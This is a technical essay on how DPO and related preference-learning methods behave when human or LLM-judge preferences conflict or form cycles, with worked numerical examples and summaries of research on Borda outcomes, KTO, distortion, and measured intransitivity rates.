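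Reaching that best possible accuracy requires a predictor that can treat each pair separately. In the two-thirds cycle, such a predictor is right on 66.7% of labels for pairs of different responses. The equal scores that minimise DPO's loss are right on only 50%. The best strict rankings reach 55.6%, because they get two of the three majorities right. So when Bradley-Terry fails, the scores with the lowest loss need not be the most accurate.

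With the 60%, 60% and 90% preferences, by contrast, the fitted scores predict every majority correctly, so their accuracy is the best possible. Their excess loss is still positive because they predict the wrong preference sizes, which accuracy doesn't measure.

High accuracy doesn't show that the policy writes better responses either, as Wills and colleagues acknowledge. In the egg example, the policy that almost always gave a response with no instructions was perfectly accurate on the one recorded pair. If the reference policy strongly favoured the rejected response, the preferred one may also remain less likely.

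### When the policy is too restricted

DPO can also fail because the policy cannot express the correct scores, even when they exist. This happens in the one-parameter example by Gopalan and colleagues in the first section, where the three responses have true rewards of 2, 3 and 1. The triangle-curl in that example is zero because the preferences come from rewards. Giving each response its own parameter would remove the error, but extra parameters don't remove the error caused by a cycle.

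Gopalan and colleagues proved that DPO chooses the scores whose predictions are closest to the true preferences, among those the policy can express. Each pair is weighted by its number of comparisons, as in Pukdee and colleagues' result, so changing how often each pair is compared can reverse the outcome. In the example, the policy gives the three responses probabilities proportional to $e^\theta$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1, and the reference policy has θ = 0 and an average reward of 2.

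At β = 10, if almost all comparisons are between the first and third responses, θ rises to about 0.1 and the average reward falls to 1.97. If almost all are between the first and second, θ falls to about −0.05 and the average reward rises to 2.02. The second outcome is very close to what RLHF would produce with the true rewards.

The example also shows that DPO can make the policy worse even when coverage is good. The reference policy gives each response a probability of one third, so no policy can make any response more than three times as likely as the reference policy does. This satisfies the global coverage condition of Song and colleagues.

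Gopalan and colleagues' remedy, AuxDPO, adds an adjustable number to the implicit score of each training response. These numbers can account for the part of the reward that the policy cannot express. A penalty applies when they include anything that would change the direction in which RLHF moves the policy. Gopalan and colleagues proved that, for large β, an idealised version approximately recovers the RLHF solution.

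They tested Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU-Pro, a set of about 12,000 difficult multiple-choice questions. The models trained either on UltraFeedback or on 80% of the MMLU-Pro questions, with the correct answer as the winner and a wrong one as the loser:

| Training data | Before training | DPO | IPO | AuxDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 25.4% | 27.1% | 31.7% | 39.3% |
| MMLU-Pro | 25.4% | 46.6% | 47.2% | 52.0% |

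AuxDPO also had a clear advantage when Gopalan and colleagues trained only a small part of the network, which fits their explanation. But IPO keeps the restriction on the policy and still beat DPO by 4.6 points after training on UltraFeedback, so some of DPO's deficit probably has another cause. AuxDPO's extra numbers, two for each training pair, might also help by absorbing noisy labels. They would not let it represent cyclic preferences, because in the theory each response still has one total score.

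### Whether richer representations expose more cycles

Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) argue in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* that the natural remedy for a restricted model, letting it distinguish more responses, can reveal more inconsistent comparisons. A reward model first converts a response into a list of features, called its representation, and then computes a score from them. Two responses with identical features must therefore receive the same score.

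Their example uses the two-thirds cycle, with features (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) for the three responses. A model that uses only the first feature cannot distinguish the first response from the third. Averaged over responses that look identical to the model, every preference is 50%, so equal scores fit perfectly and the cycle does not appear. A model that uses both features can distinguish all three responses, but then no scores can fit the cycle.

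Dong and colleagues divide the excess loss accordingly. The embedding loss is the information lost when the representation merges responses that people distinguish. The agreement cost is the remaining misfit between the preferences visible through the representation and the model's scores. The two add up exactly to the excess loss. Working out their example gives:

| | First feature only | Both features |
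|---|---|---|
| Embedding loss | 0.038 | 0 |
| Agreement cost | 0 | 0.038 |
| Total excess loss | 0.038 | 0.038 |
| Lower bound by Dong and colleagues | 0.037 | 0.012 |

The richer representation moved the loss from one category to the other without changing the total. More generally, a richer representation that keeps every distinction the poorer one made cannot raise the lowest achievable total, because all the earlier scores are still available. The agreement cost of the best scores can therefore rise by no more than the embedding loss falls.

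The proved tradeoff is between two lower bounds, and the true losses need not follow them. As the representation gains features, the lower bound on the embedding loss never rises, while a lower bound based on the number of visible cycles never falls. In the example above, the combined bound falls by two thirds but the total loss doesn't change.

Dong and colleagues extend the analysis to DPO by treating the implicit score as a sum over tokens, where each term depends on features of the text up to that token. If these features show where two responses begin to differ, splitting the score into tokens adds no further restriction, and the same division into embedding loss and agreement cost applies. One constant in the published DPO bound appears to be wrong. The embedding term has a factor of 8, but the reward-model version has 2, and the argument works with 2. For the three responses above,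 with only the first feature and each response treated as a single token, the factor of 8 gives a lower bound of 0.148 on a loss that is actually 0.038.

Dong and colleagues ran experiments on synthetic preferences and three real datasets. Jester contains people's ratings of jokes, Sushi contains people's rankings of types of sushi, and MT-Bench contains human comparisons of chatbot answers in two-turn conversations. They turned the joke texts, sushi names and answers into features with small pretrained sentence encoders, using two encoders for Jester and Sushi and one for MT-Bench. They report that in every case the embedding loss fell and the agreement cost rose as they increased the number of feature dimensions. They present the results as curves without listing the values, so the sizes of the changes are hard to compare across datasets.

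The total was often lowest at an intermediate number of dimensions. On the synthetic data, each larger representation kept all the features of the smaller ones, so a perfectly fitted reward model could not have got worse with more dimensions. Any rise there must come from how Dong and colleagues fitted the scores or estimated the losses. For DPO, they used the same trained policy for every number of dimensions and averaged its implicit scores over responses that the representation could not distinguish. The total could therefore rise simply because that policy's scores fitted the preferences badly. A coarse representation may still help when comparisons are few, because similar responses then share labels, but the theory assumes known preference probabilities and doesn't cover this benefit.

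Dong and colleagues also considered training the representation and the reward together over several rounds. After each round, high-reward responses become more common in the data. They proved that neither the error from merging responses nor the share of cycles is guaranteed to shrink. The process can settle only when all responses remaining in the data have the same reward. In a ten-round simulation on synthetic preferences, the total excess loss increased.

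The agreement cost can rise without cycles, as it would with the 60%, 60% and 90% preferences. In Jester and Sushi, each person's ratings or rankings are transitive by construction, so any inconsistency comes from pooling people with different tastes. Only MT-Bench includes language model responses.

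## What DPO learns when preferences conflict

When no set of scores can reproduce people's preferences, DPO fits the closest scores, which depend on which pairs annotators compared. Suppose A beats B with probability 0.9, B beats C with probability 0.6, and C beats A with probability 0.6. If the dataset covers all three pairs equally, DPO ranks A first, C second and B last. If nobody compared A with B, DPO ranks B first, C second and A last.

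### One missing comparison

Leaving out any of the three pairs gives a different order:

| Pairs in the dataset | Order DPO learns | Prediction for the missing pair | True preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three, equally often | A, C, B | none | none |
| B–C and C–A | B, C, A | A beats B 31% of the time | 90% |
| A–B and C–A | C, A, B | B beats C 7% of the time | 60% |
| A–B and B–C | A, B, C | C beats A 7% of the time | 60% |

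Each two-pair dataset can be fit exactly, because two score differences can always match two probabilities. With all three pairs, the best-fitting scores are 0.417 for A, 0 for C and −0.417 for B. These scores predict that A beats B 70% of the time, but they reverse the majority preference on the other two pairs. The order in each of the other three rows agrees with two of the three majorities.

A dataset can easily lack one pair. For example, if C comes from an existing model and developers compare every new response only with C, they never compare A with B. If the reference policy gives each response a probability of one third and β is 0.1, the policy trained on all three pairs answers A 98% of the time. Without the A–B pair, the policy answers B 98% of the time, even though B loses to A nine times in ten.

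A few A–B labels are enough to change the order. When the other two pairs split the remaining comparisons equally, A comes first if A–B labels make up more than one ninth of all comparisons, and B comes first if they make up less. At exactly one ninth, every response wins half its comparisons, and DPO returns the reference policy.

The training loss does not reveal the conflict. Its minimum is 0.652 per label with all three pairs and 0.673 without the A–B pair, even though the model fits the remaining two pairs perfectly and the cycle is no longer visible in the data. The 0.673 comes entirely from disagreement within those two 60–40 pairs. A validation set with the same two pairs would not reveal the conflict either.

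Pukdee and colleagues proved that if the recorded preferences fit the Bradley-Terry model, training recovers the true probabilities, but only for pairs compared in the data. The two-pair datasets fit the model, so the guarantee covers the pairs they include but not the missing one. Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, show that a lower DPO loss need not mean a higher win rate, partly because a fixed dataset determines which pairs count. They recommend choosing checkpoints by win rate. This would work in the example, where the policy trained without the A–B pair would win only 40% of comparisons against the reference policy and the one trained on all three pairs would win 60%, counting identical responses as half a win. But measuring those win rates requires new labels, including some comparing A with B.

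Even with one pair per prompt, preferences can form a cycle across prompts. Suppose the network learns a score for each of three answer styles, A, B and C, and that A is preferred to B on some prompts, B to C on others, and C to A on the rest. The style that DPO favours everywhere then depends on how often each pair of styles was compared.

The percentages in this example are possible only if some annotators hold cyclic preferences themselves or different people label different pairs. A consistent ranking agrees with at most two of "A beats B", "B beats C" and "C beats A", so if the same annotators labeled every pair and each ranked the responses consistently, the three probabilities would add up to at most 2. Here they add up to 2.1. Lowering 0.9 to 0.8 brings the sum down to 2 and leaves both of DPO's orders unchanged. In the earlier medical example, the new percentages would mean that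 40% of annotators care most about accuracy, 20% about brevity and 40% about tone. None of these annotators ranks the answers A, C, B, which is the order DPO learns from all three pairs.

### The link to the Borda score

The order A, C, B is the order of the responses' Borda scores. Suppose the two responses in each pair come independently from one distribution μ. Setting the derivative of the loss to zero then gives, for every response i,

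$$\sum_j \mu_j\,\sigma(r_i-r_j)=\sum_j \mu_j\,P(i\succ j).$$

The right-hand side is the Borda score of i, its probability of beating a randomly drawn response. The left-hand side is the same increasing function of $r_i$ for every response, so a response with a higher Borda score has a higher fitted score. In the cycle, the Borda scores are 0.6 for A, 0.5 for C and 0.4 for B.

Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, credit this result to Siththaranjan and colleagues and note that it requires unrestricted reward functions. It also depends on which pairs are compared and how often. Suppose the data contain only A–B and B–C comparisons, and A wins 90% of its comparisons, B 35% and C 40%. DPO still ranks B above C, because most of B's losses were to A, a strong opponent.

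A response's Borda score depends on which opponents it faces. Zhang and Ranganath proved that under Bradley-Terry, a single solution maximises the win rate against every opponent. In the cycle, no solution does this, because A has the highest win rate against B, B has the highest against C, and C has the highest against A.

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) uses a vote on colours to show how Borda can overrule a majority even without a cycle. Two people rank red first, then green, then blue. Three rank blue first, then red, then green. A colour's Borda score is the number of colours ranked below it, added up over all five people, which gives red 7, blue 6 and green 2. Blue is the Condorcet winner, because three of the five people prefer it to each alternative, but DPO would favour red. Its fitted scores predict that about 58% of people prefer red to blue, when only 40% do.

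If the vote offered only red and blue, blue would win. Adding green, which every voter ranks directly below red, makes red win. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) warns of such "clone effects", in which adding similar options changes the winner. In preference data, a model that generates many slightly worse versions of one answer could raise that answer's score in the same way.

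*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* also suggests that the loss itself may make models sound like a "safe average", because Borda favors broadly acceptable options. This is plausible, though safety training and the choice of annotators could have the same effect. The Borda outcome is not clearly wrong, because everyone ranks red first or second, while two of the five people rank blue last.

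### Conditions under which the majority winner comes first

*Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) reports a more favourable result for data with at most one label per pair of responses. The reward model then gives the Condorcet winner, if one exists, the highest score, even if there are cycles among the other responses. With one label per pair, every recorded preference is 0% or 100%, so a response that beats all the others also has the highest possible Borda score. DPO fits its implicit scores with the same loss, so the same argument applies to DPO if those scores are unrestricted.

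However, the Condorcet winner in this result is the winner of the recorded comparisons, which may not be the population's favourite. In the colour example, suppose a different randomly chosen person labels each of the three pairs. Blue wins both of its comparisons 36% of the time, red wins both of its comparisons 40% of the time, and the labels form a cycle the remaining 24% of the time. Red is therefore more likely to be the recorded winner, even though blue is the true majority winner. With only one pair per prompt, the result guarantees little more than that the labelled winner gets the higher score.

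Xiao, Shi and colleagues propose replacing individual labels with the majority's choice before training when several people label each pair. The reward model then follows the Copeland rule, which ranks responses by how many alternatives each one beats in a majority vote. With enough labels, blue would beat two colours, red would beat one and green would beat none.

Majority voting discards the size of each majority. A 60% preference becomes 100%, and this apparent certainty drives DPO's margins towards infinity. In the A–B–C cycle, A's 90% win over B would count no more than B's 60% win over C, so each response would have one win and DPO would return the reference policy. Majority voting also doesn't help when a pair is missing. Without the A–B comparison, the order is still B, C, A.

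### When unanimous preferences are reversed

Ge and colleagues studied scores that are weighted sums of fixed features, like those of the log-linear policies described earlier. They proved that fitting such scores with the logistic loss, or many other convex losses, can violate two basic conditions. Pareto optimality requires that if everyone prefers one response to another, the preferred response ranks higher. Pairwise majority consistency requires that if some ranking agrees with the majority on every pair, and the scores can express it, training produces that ranking.

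A small example shows how a unanimous preference can get lost. Suppose the only features of an answer are its numbers of examples and citations. For 60% of annotators, an example is worth 1 point and a citation costs half a point. For the other 40%, a citation is worth 1 point and an example costs half a point. Everyone therefore prefers an answer with one more of each. The dataset compares two pairs:

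| Difference between the answers | Share preferring the longer answer |
|---|---|
| 1 more example, 3 more citations | 40% |
| 6 more examples, 2 more citations | 60% |

The weights that fit both rows exactly are 0.127 per example and −0.177 per citation. An answer with one more example and one more citation now scores lower, although every annotator would prefer it. The labels record how many people prefer an answer but not how much better they find it, so the fit treats large and small differences in content as equally strong evidence.

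This example works because the dataset omits the comparison on which everyone agrees. Ge and colleagues' theorem is stronger because its proof uses a dataset in which every pair is compared equally often. But the theorem assumes fixed features, while a language model's features can change during training. If scores are unrestricted and every pair is compared equally often, Borda satisfies Pareto optimality but not pairwise majority consistency.

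Majority voting doesn't solve the problem for linear scores. Ge and colleagues proved that any linear rule that uses only which option each majority prefers, and not the size of the majority, must violate Pareto optimality. They designed a different rule that satisfies both conditions. According to Dong and colleagues, Hollender and Kraiczy found that suitably reweighting the Bradley-Terry loss can also enforce both conditions.

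### What comparisons leave out

Even a perfect count of preferences may be a poor guide to how much people benefit. Suppose 60 people each gain 1 point more from answer A than from answer B, and 40 people each gain 10 points more from B than from A. B gives the greater total benefit, 400 points to 60, but if everyone labels according to their own interests, the data show only a 60–40 majority for A.

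Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, study this loss of welfare when a single model serves people with different preferences. They measure it by distortion, the best achievable average benefit divided by the average benefit of the learned policy. According to Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025), in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, Gölz and colleagues showed that every algorithm that learns from preferences has a minimum distortion because it must reconcile disagreeing annotators. Gölz and colleagues also found that methods that seek a von Neumann winner have better guarantees than RLHF and DPO.

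Zhao and colleagues argue that comparisons can fall short even when annotators never disagree. They treat a pretrained model as a collection of strategies, and further training as learning which strategy to use for each question. The model cannot always tell which strategy suits a question, so it must use some strategies on groups of questions. The questions then play the role of voters. Putting numbers to their example gives:

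| Strategy | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Total benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2.0 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1.0 |
| C | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 2.7 |

If the model must use one strategy for all three questions, C is best. But A beats C on two of them and has the highest Borda score. Replacing each 0.9 with 0.1 would leave every comparison unchanged but cut C's total to 0.3, making A the best choice. An algorithm given only error-free comparisons cannot distinguish the two cases, however many comparisons it gets.

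Zhao and colleagues proved that, for any pretrained model and any learning algorithm, there is some objective on which the trained model is far from optimal. The distortion grows at least in proportion to the square root of the number of strategies. They assume far more possible questions than strategies or internal representations, but they allow unlimited comparisons, including new ones during training. In the example, a model that could recognise each question would avoid the loss by using A on the first two and B on the third.

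*Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) proves that no algorithm using only comparisons can always select the most preferred model among those available, because comparisons don't show how to weigh an improvement on one prompt against a loss on another. In a DPO run that tracked 100 validation examples, performance on some worsened throughout training. This confirms that DPO makes such trade-offs, though it doesn't show that they were bad.

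The impossibility disappears if noise in the labels reveals the strength of preferences. Under the usual Bradley-Terry model, an annotator would choose A over C only 52% of the time on questions 1 and 2, but C over A 71% of the time on question 3. Averaged over the three questions, C would beat A 55% of the time, so the labels would show its advantage. DPO assumes this kind of noise. Zhao and colleagues doubt that real noise is so informative, and they proved that the distortion can be even larger if the odds of a choice equal the ratio of the benefits. An LLM judge that always repeats its choice would provide no such noise.

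The paper connects the theory to reasoning models, which often backtrack, meaning they stop and reconsider earlier steps. The test used 50 maths and reasoning questions, each with two correct answers, one that backtracked and one that didn't. Gemini 2.0 Pro, as the annotator, chose the direct answer in a large majority of pairs. But preferring the shorter of two correct answers is reasonable, and the test left out questions on which backtracking would have turned a wrong answer into a right one. The test shows how preference labels could discourage a useful habit, but it doesn't measure the net effect on reasoning.

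A few numerical ratings could help. Zhao and colleagues cite a voting method that keeps distortion below a constant using a number of ratings proportional to the squared logarithm of the number of strategies. Annotators could, for example, flag especially poor answers or record how strongly they prefer one answer to another. The ratings would still need to reflect the actual benefit, and Zhao and colleagues leave open how to design them.

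### Contradictory labels on one pair

In *KTO*, Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) raise the separate concern that DPO may leave a minority's choice more probable than the majority's. They introduce Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which trains on individual responses marked desirable or undesirable. When the data contain pairs, KTO treats each preferred response as desirable and each rejected one as undesirable.

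Their Theorem 4.3 considers a prompt with only two possible responses, where a share p of the labels favours A and the rest favour B. The best DPO policy satisfies

$$\frac{\pi(A)}{\pi(B)}=\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B)}.$$

B remains more probable if the reference policy favours it strongly enough to outweigh the labels. The next table shows how many times as probable as A it must be under the reference policy:

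| Share preferring A | β = 1 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 51% | 1.04 | 1.5 |
| 55% | 1.2 | 7.4 |
| 60% | 1.5 | 58 |
| 80% | 4 | about 1,050,000 |

At β = 0.1, the usual default, the response preferred by a 60% majority ends up less probable than B only if the reference policy favours B by more than about 58 to 1. That ratio is not extreme for long texts, since an average advantage of about 2% per token produces it over 200 tokens. But a user is unlikely to see either exact text, so it may matter little which of the two is more probable.

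Whether this outcome is a fault depends on the purpose of the reference policy. The labels have still moved the policy towards A, and DPO gives A the higher implicit score. RLHF would do the same, because the KL penalty is meant to weigh the labels against the reference policy's existing behaviour. The penalty is working as intended if that behaviour reflects useful knowledge, but if B is a common error that training was supposed to correct, β is too large for that pair.

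The theorem's comparison with KTO is also uneven, because it concerns the final policy for DPO but only the direction of an update for KTO. Starting from the reference policy, DPO also raises A's probability relative to B's, but it stops when the margin matches the 60–40 split. KTO, with its default settings, keeps pushing towards A however large A's lead becomes. Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge that always favouring the majority conflicts with many theories of fairness.

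KTO often did better than DPO in the KTO paper's experiments. After one pass over UltraFeedback, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 53.5% on GSM8K with KTO and 40.0% with DPO, but on TydiQA, a multilingual question-answering test, it scored 31.2 with KTO and 36.5 with DPO. In a human study with 214 comparisons per method, people preferred KTO's answers to the dataset's own answers 72.9% of the time and DPO's answers 62.1% of the time.

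Ethayarajh and colleagues attribute part of this advantage to KTO's handling of noisy and intransitive feedback, but they did not vary either one. The noise explanation has some indirect support. KTO gives little weight to an example whose implicit score is already extreme in either direction, so a label that strongly contradicts the policy can have little effect, whereas DPO gives such labels the most weight. When Ethayarajh and colleagues changed KTO's loss to resemble DPO's in this respect, KTO's GSM8K score fell to 42.5%.

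KTO does not solve the problem of cycles. Bradley-Terry scores can represent a 60–40 split on one pair exactly, so the theorem doesn't cover the failure caused by the cycle among A, B and C. On that cycle, KTO's default loss raises the probability of responses that win more often than they lose. When the dataset covers all three pairs, A wins 65% of its comparisons and B wins 35%. Without the A–B pair, A wins 40% and B wins 60%. KTO would therefore favour A on the full dataset and B on the incomplete one, the same reversal as under DPO.

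## How often preferences over responses form cycles

Estimates of how often preferences form cycles range from about 1% of triples (sets of three responses) to more than 20%, depending on who judges and how researchers count. Noise accounts for part of that range, because labels can form a cycle even when the underlying preferences fit a ranking. Most preference datasets cannot reveal cycles because they don't contain labels for all three pairs in any triple.

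### Telling real cycles from noise

Suppose people prefer A to B 60% of the time, B to C 60% of the time and A to C 69% of the time, which fits the Bradley-Terry model. If each pair gets one label, the chance that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.31, or about 11%. The chance of the reverse cycle is 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.69, also about 11%. So about 22% of such triples look cyclic even though the underlying preferences are transitive.

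Collecting several independent labels per pair and taking the majority helps, but not in every case:

| Labels per pair | False cycles, preferences of 60%, 60% and 69% | False cycles, three equally good responses | Cycles found when a true two-thirds cycle exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22% | 25% | 33% |
| 5 | 16% | 25% | 50% |
| 25 | 4% | 25% | 88% |

When responses are equally good, either response in a pair is equally likely to win the majority vote, so a quarter of triples look cyclic no matter how many people vote. A measured cycle rate therefore means little without some idea of how close the responses were in quality.

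The direction of the loops is more informative. Under the Bradley-Terry model, single labels produce loops in both directions equally often, as in the 11% and 11% above. In the two-thirds cycle, they produce the true loop 30% of the time and its reverse 4% of the time. A researcher who labels the same triple many times could therefore recognise a real cycle if one direction appears more often than the other.

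The rate of false cycles also depends on whether the same people label all three pairs. With preferences of 60%, 60% and 69%, three separate labels on each pair produce a false majority cycle 19% of the time. If three people each rank all three responses consistently, the rate can be as low as 4%.

If no two responses are exactly tied, researchers can test for cycles by checking only groups of three. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) proved in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* that, without ties, the responses in any longer cycle include three that form a cycle themselves. For example, suppose A beats B, B beats C, C beats D and D beats A. If C beats A, then A, B and C form a cycle, and if A beats C, then A, C and D do.

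Statistical tests measure how strong the evidence for cycles is. They usually test weak stochastic transitivity, which means that majority preferences are transitive. Most tests take this as the null hypothesis and will rarely reject it when there are few labels, so a dataset may pass only because it is too small.

Toyoda (2026), in *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity*, reversed the procedure. The test assumes that transitivity fails and accepts it only if the data are far enough from every possible cycle. At the 5% level, the test statistic must exceed 4.23. Observed shares of 60%, 60% and 69% give a statistic of 8.1 with 100 labels per pair but only 4.0 with 50, so 50 labels would be too few to confirm even this fairly clear ranking.

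Toyoda's simulations used up to 15 items and 100 to 900 comparisons per pair. With 15 responses to a single prompt, even 100 comparisons per pair would require 10,500 labels. The test requires the same number of labels for every pair, and Toyoda leaves sparse designs to future work.

### Cycles in one person's choices

The classic evidence that an individual's preferences can form a cycle comes from Amos Tversky's 1969 paper *Intransitivity of Preferences*. Participants chose repeatedly between gambles in which a larger prize came with a smaller chance of winning. Some chose the larger prize when comparing neighbouring gambles, whose chances of winning were nearly equal, but the safer gamble when comparing the two ends of the range, where the chances clearly differed. Together, these choices form a cycle. But Tversky selected participants who had shown signs of this pattern in a preliminary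 session, so the experiment doesn't show how common such cycles are.

Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober disputed this interpretation in *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011). They argued that nearly all such data fit a person who has a consistent ranking at any moment but whose ranking varies between occasions. As with a group of annotators, such a mixture can produce a cycle provided the three probabilities around it add up to no more than 2. If a person chooses A over B, B over C and C over A 60% of the time each, the total is 1.8. That person violates weak stochastic transitivity but may never have held a cyclic preference.

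The dispute matters more for psychology than for DPO, because the DPO loss depends only on how often each response wins. It can't distinguish a person who alternates between rankings from one whose preferences really are cyclic.

Cycles appear rare when people judge text by a familiar standard. *Transitivity, Time Consumption, and Quality of Preference Judgments in Crowdsourcing* (Hui and Berberich, 2017) cites work by Carterette and colleagues in which six trained judges compared documents by their relevance to a search query. Their judgments were transitive in 99% of triples. The same judge compared all three pairs in a triple, so the figure measures each judge's self-consistency.

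### Cycles in pooled human judgements

Hui and Berberich tested whether transitivity holds when different people label different pairs, as they usually do in preference datasets. They took 12 search queries with 12 documents each and had crowdworkers compare all 66 pairs of documents for each query. At least three workers judged each pair, and a majority vote, weighted by the workers' accuracy where necessary, decided the result.

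When workers had to choose a winner, 96% of triples were transitive, with a range of 91% to 100% across queries. The other 4% were cycles. When workers could also declare a tie, only 75% of triples were transitive, but most of this drop has nothing to do with cycles:

| Ties in the triple | Share of triples that were transitive |
|---|---|
| None | 98% |
| One | 90% |
| Two or more | 32% |

In a typical failure of transitivity with two ties, workers find A and B equally relevant, and B and C equally relevant, but prefer A to C. This happens when differences too small to notice add up. It breaks the formal rule for ties, but a score can still represent it by rating A slightly above B, and B slightly above C.

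Even the 4% may be mostly noise. Hui and Berberich chose four documents from each of three relevance grades, so 12 of the 220 triples per query contain documents of a single grade. If workers guess when comparing documents of the same grade, and the majority independently gets 2.5% of comparisons between grades wrong, these guesses and errors alone would make about 3.7% of triples look cyclic. That matches the observed rate before rounding, so noise could explain the result, though this does not rule out real cycles.

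Results from other kinds of data are similar. *Social Choice Random Utility Models of Intransitive Pairwise Comparisons* (2018) fits models of cyclic preferences to elections, joke ratings and results from a fighting game. It cites earlier work that observed that large amounts of intransitivity are rare in competitions. For the fighting game, a model that allowed cycles gave largely the same win probabilities as a model with one score per character.

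Judgments of document relevance probably form cycles less often than preferences over chatbot answers, because all the judges apply roughly the same criterion. Chatbot answers can differ in accuracy, length, tone and politics, and people may disagree about which of these matters most. None of the studies above measured how often repeated human comparisons of chatbot answers form cycles, though these comparisons are the data most relevant to DPO.

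Existing human datasets are not well suited to measuring how often preferences form cycles. *LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026) contains 1.3 million human comparisons of long answers to about 300,000 questions, but the paper tested only LLM judges for cycles. Many of the human labels come from votes on Reddit and Stack Exchange, where a later comment with a higher score counts as the winner. These labels can't form cycles because they rank comments by score.

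MT-Bench, which Dong and colleagues used in their work on representations, does include human comparisons of several pairs of responses per question. But its 80 questions and six models allow 1,200 pairs, and *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) reports only 1,689 human-evaluated items for the first turn of conversation. With about 1.4 labels per pair, false cycles would be common.

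### Cycles in the labels of LLM judges

Measurements for LLM judges are much easier to find because researchers can cheaply have a judge compare every pair. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, compared answers from three models at a time on AlpacaEval instructions. Tripathi and colleagues tested two Llama 3 judges on UltraFeedback and HelpSteer2, another preference dataset. Jahan and colleagues had three judges compare long-form answers.

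| Study | Judge | Data | Intransitive triples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | AlpacaEval | 4.0% to 8.5% |
| Xu and colleagues | GPT-3.5-Turbo | AlpacaEval | 20.9% to 22.9% |
| Tripathi and colleagues | Llama 3 70B | UltraFeedback | 7.6% |
| Tripathi and colleagues | Llama 3 8B | UltraFeedback | 10.8% |
| Jahan and colleagues | GPT-4o | Long-form answers | 4.7% |
| Jahan and colleagues | Llama 4 Scout | Long-form answers | 12.2% |
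| Jahan and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Long-form answers | 15.3% |

These percentages are not directly comparable. Tripathi and colleagues looked for cases in which A beats B and B beats C but A does not beat C. A tie between A and C would also meet that description, so their rates may include triples that are not cycles.

Jahan and colleagues classed a triple as untestable if the judge's first two choices already ruled out a cycle, for example because B beat both A and C. If they excluded these triples from the total, as seems likely from the label, their rates overstate how common cycles are among all triples. If the letters A, B and C were assigned to responses at random, all cycles but only a third of transitive triples would be testable. GPT-4o's 4.7% would then correspond to about 1.6% of all triples, and Gemini's 15.3% to about 5.7%.

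GPT-3.5-Turbo's rate of cycles is close to the 25% expected if a coin toss decided each of the three preferences. Xu and colleagues attribute this to its strong position bias, a tendency to choose a response because of where it appears in the prompt. On more than 96% of instructions, swapping the order of the responses reversed at least one of its three preferences. The model's rate of cycles was also about the same whether the models that wrote the responses were close in quality or far apart, which suggests that its preferences often did not depend on quality.

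GPT-4-Turbo behaved more like a competent but imperfect judge, with cycles least common (4.0%) when the best and worst of the three models were far apart and most common (8.5%) when all three were similar. Noise around a single ranking would produce the same pattern. Position bias cannot be the only cause, because some cycles remained on instructions where swapping the order of the answers changed none of its preferences. Xu and colleagues suggest that the judge may apply different criteria to different pairs when answers are similar in quality.

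A developer can remove some of these cycles. Averaging the judge's preferences over both orders of the responses reduced GPT-4-Turbo's intransitivity by 17% to 44% compared with choosing the order at random. Giving the judge a checklist helped slightly. Asking it to reason before answering reduced position bias but produced more intransitive preferences. Allowing ties also produced more intransitive preferences. *ELSPR* (2025) describes the gains from prompting as limited and proposes cleaning up the judge's training data instead.

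In both studies that compared a stronger and a weaker judge from the same family, the stronger judge was more consistent. All the judges in the table date from 2025 or earlier, so current models may well produce fewer cycles, though greater consistency would not make their preferences match people's.

#### Averages over many prompts

Although there were cycles on individual instructions, Xu and colleagues found none among the 1,140 triples formed by the 20 models they compared when they averaged GPT-4-Turbo's preferences over all instructions. When GPT-4-Turbo judged each pair only once, in a random order, cycles appeared but were rare.

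The averages did not fit the Bradley-Terry model exactly either. As judge, GPT-4-Turbo rated its own answers equal to GPT-4o's and preferred GPT-4o's answers to Claude 3 Opus's 68% of the time. Under the model, it should also have preferred its own answers to Claude 3 Opus's 68% of the time, but it did so 72% of the time. The log-odds around this triple sum to 0.19, compared with 2.08 for the two-thirds cycle.

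Small deviations of this kind were enough to change rankings. Xu and colleagues ranked the models 20 times, each time by win rate against a different baseline model. Only 20% of models kept the same position in every ranking. This resembles the earlier example in which developers compare every response with C, except that here the majority preferences don't form a cycle.

DPO trains on individual prompts, where the judge's cycles occur. But because the network shares parameters across prompts, it may learn mostly the average preferences, which were close to transitive.

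#### Scores and separate criteria

A judge that gives each response one fixed score cannot produce a cycle, so preference pairs built from UltraFeedback's overall scores or from a reward model are transitive within each prompt. A low cycle rate in such datasets results from the labelling method and is not evidence about people's preferences. Researchers can still construct cycles from UltraFeedback by using its ratings on separate criteria.

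Judges are also less easily swayed by style when they score responses separately than when they compare them directly. Tripathi and colleagues rewrote the losing response to be more assertive, wordier or more flattering without changing its content. This reversed the judge's preference in about 35% of pairwise comparisons but only 9% of cases in which the judge scored each response separately. However, separate scores can miss small differences that a direct comparison would reveal.

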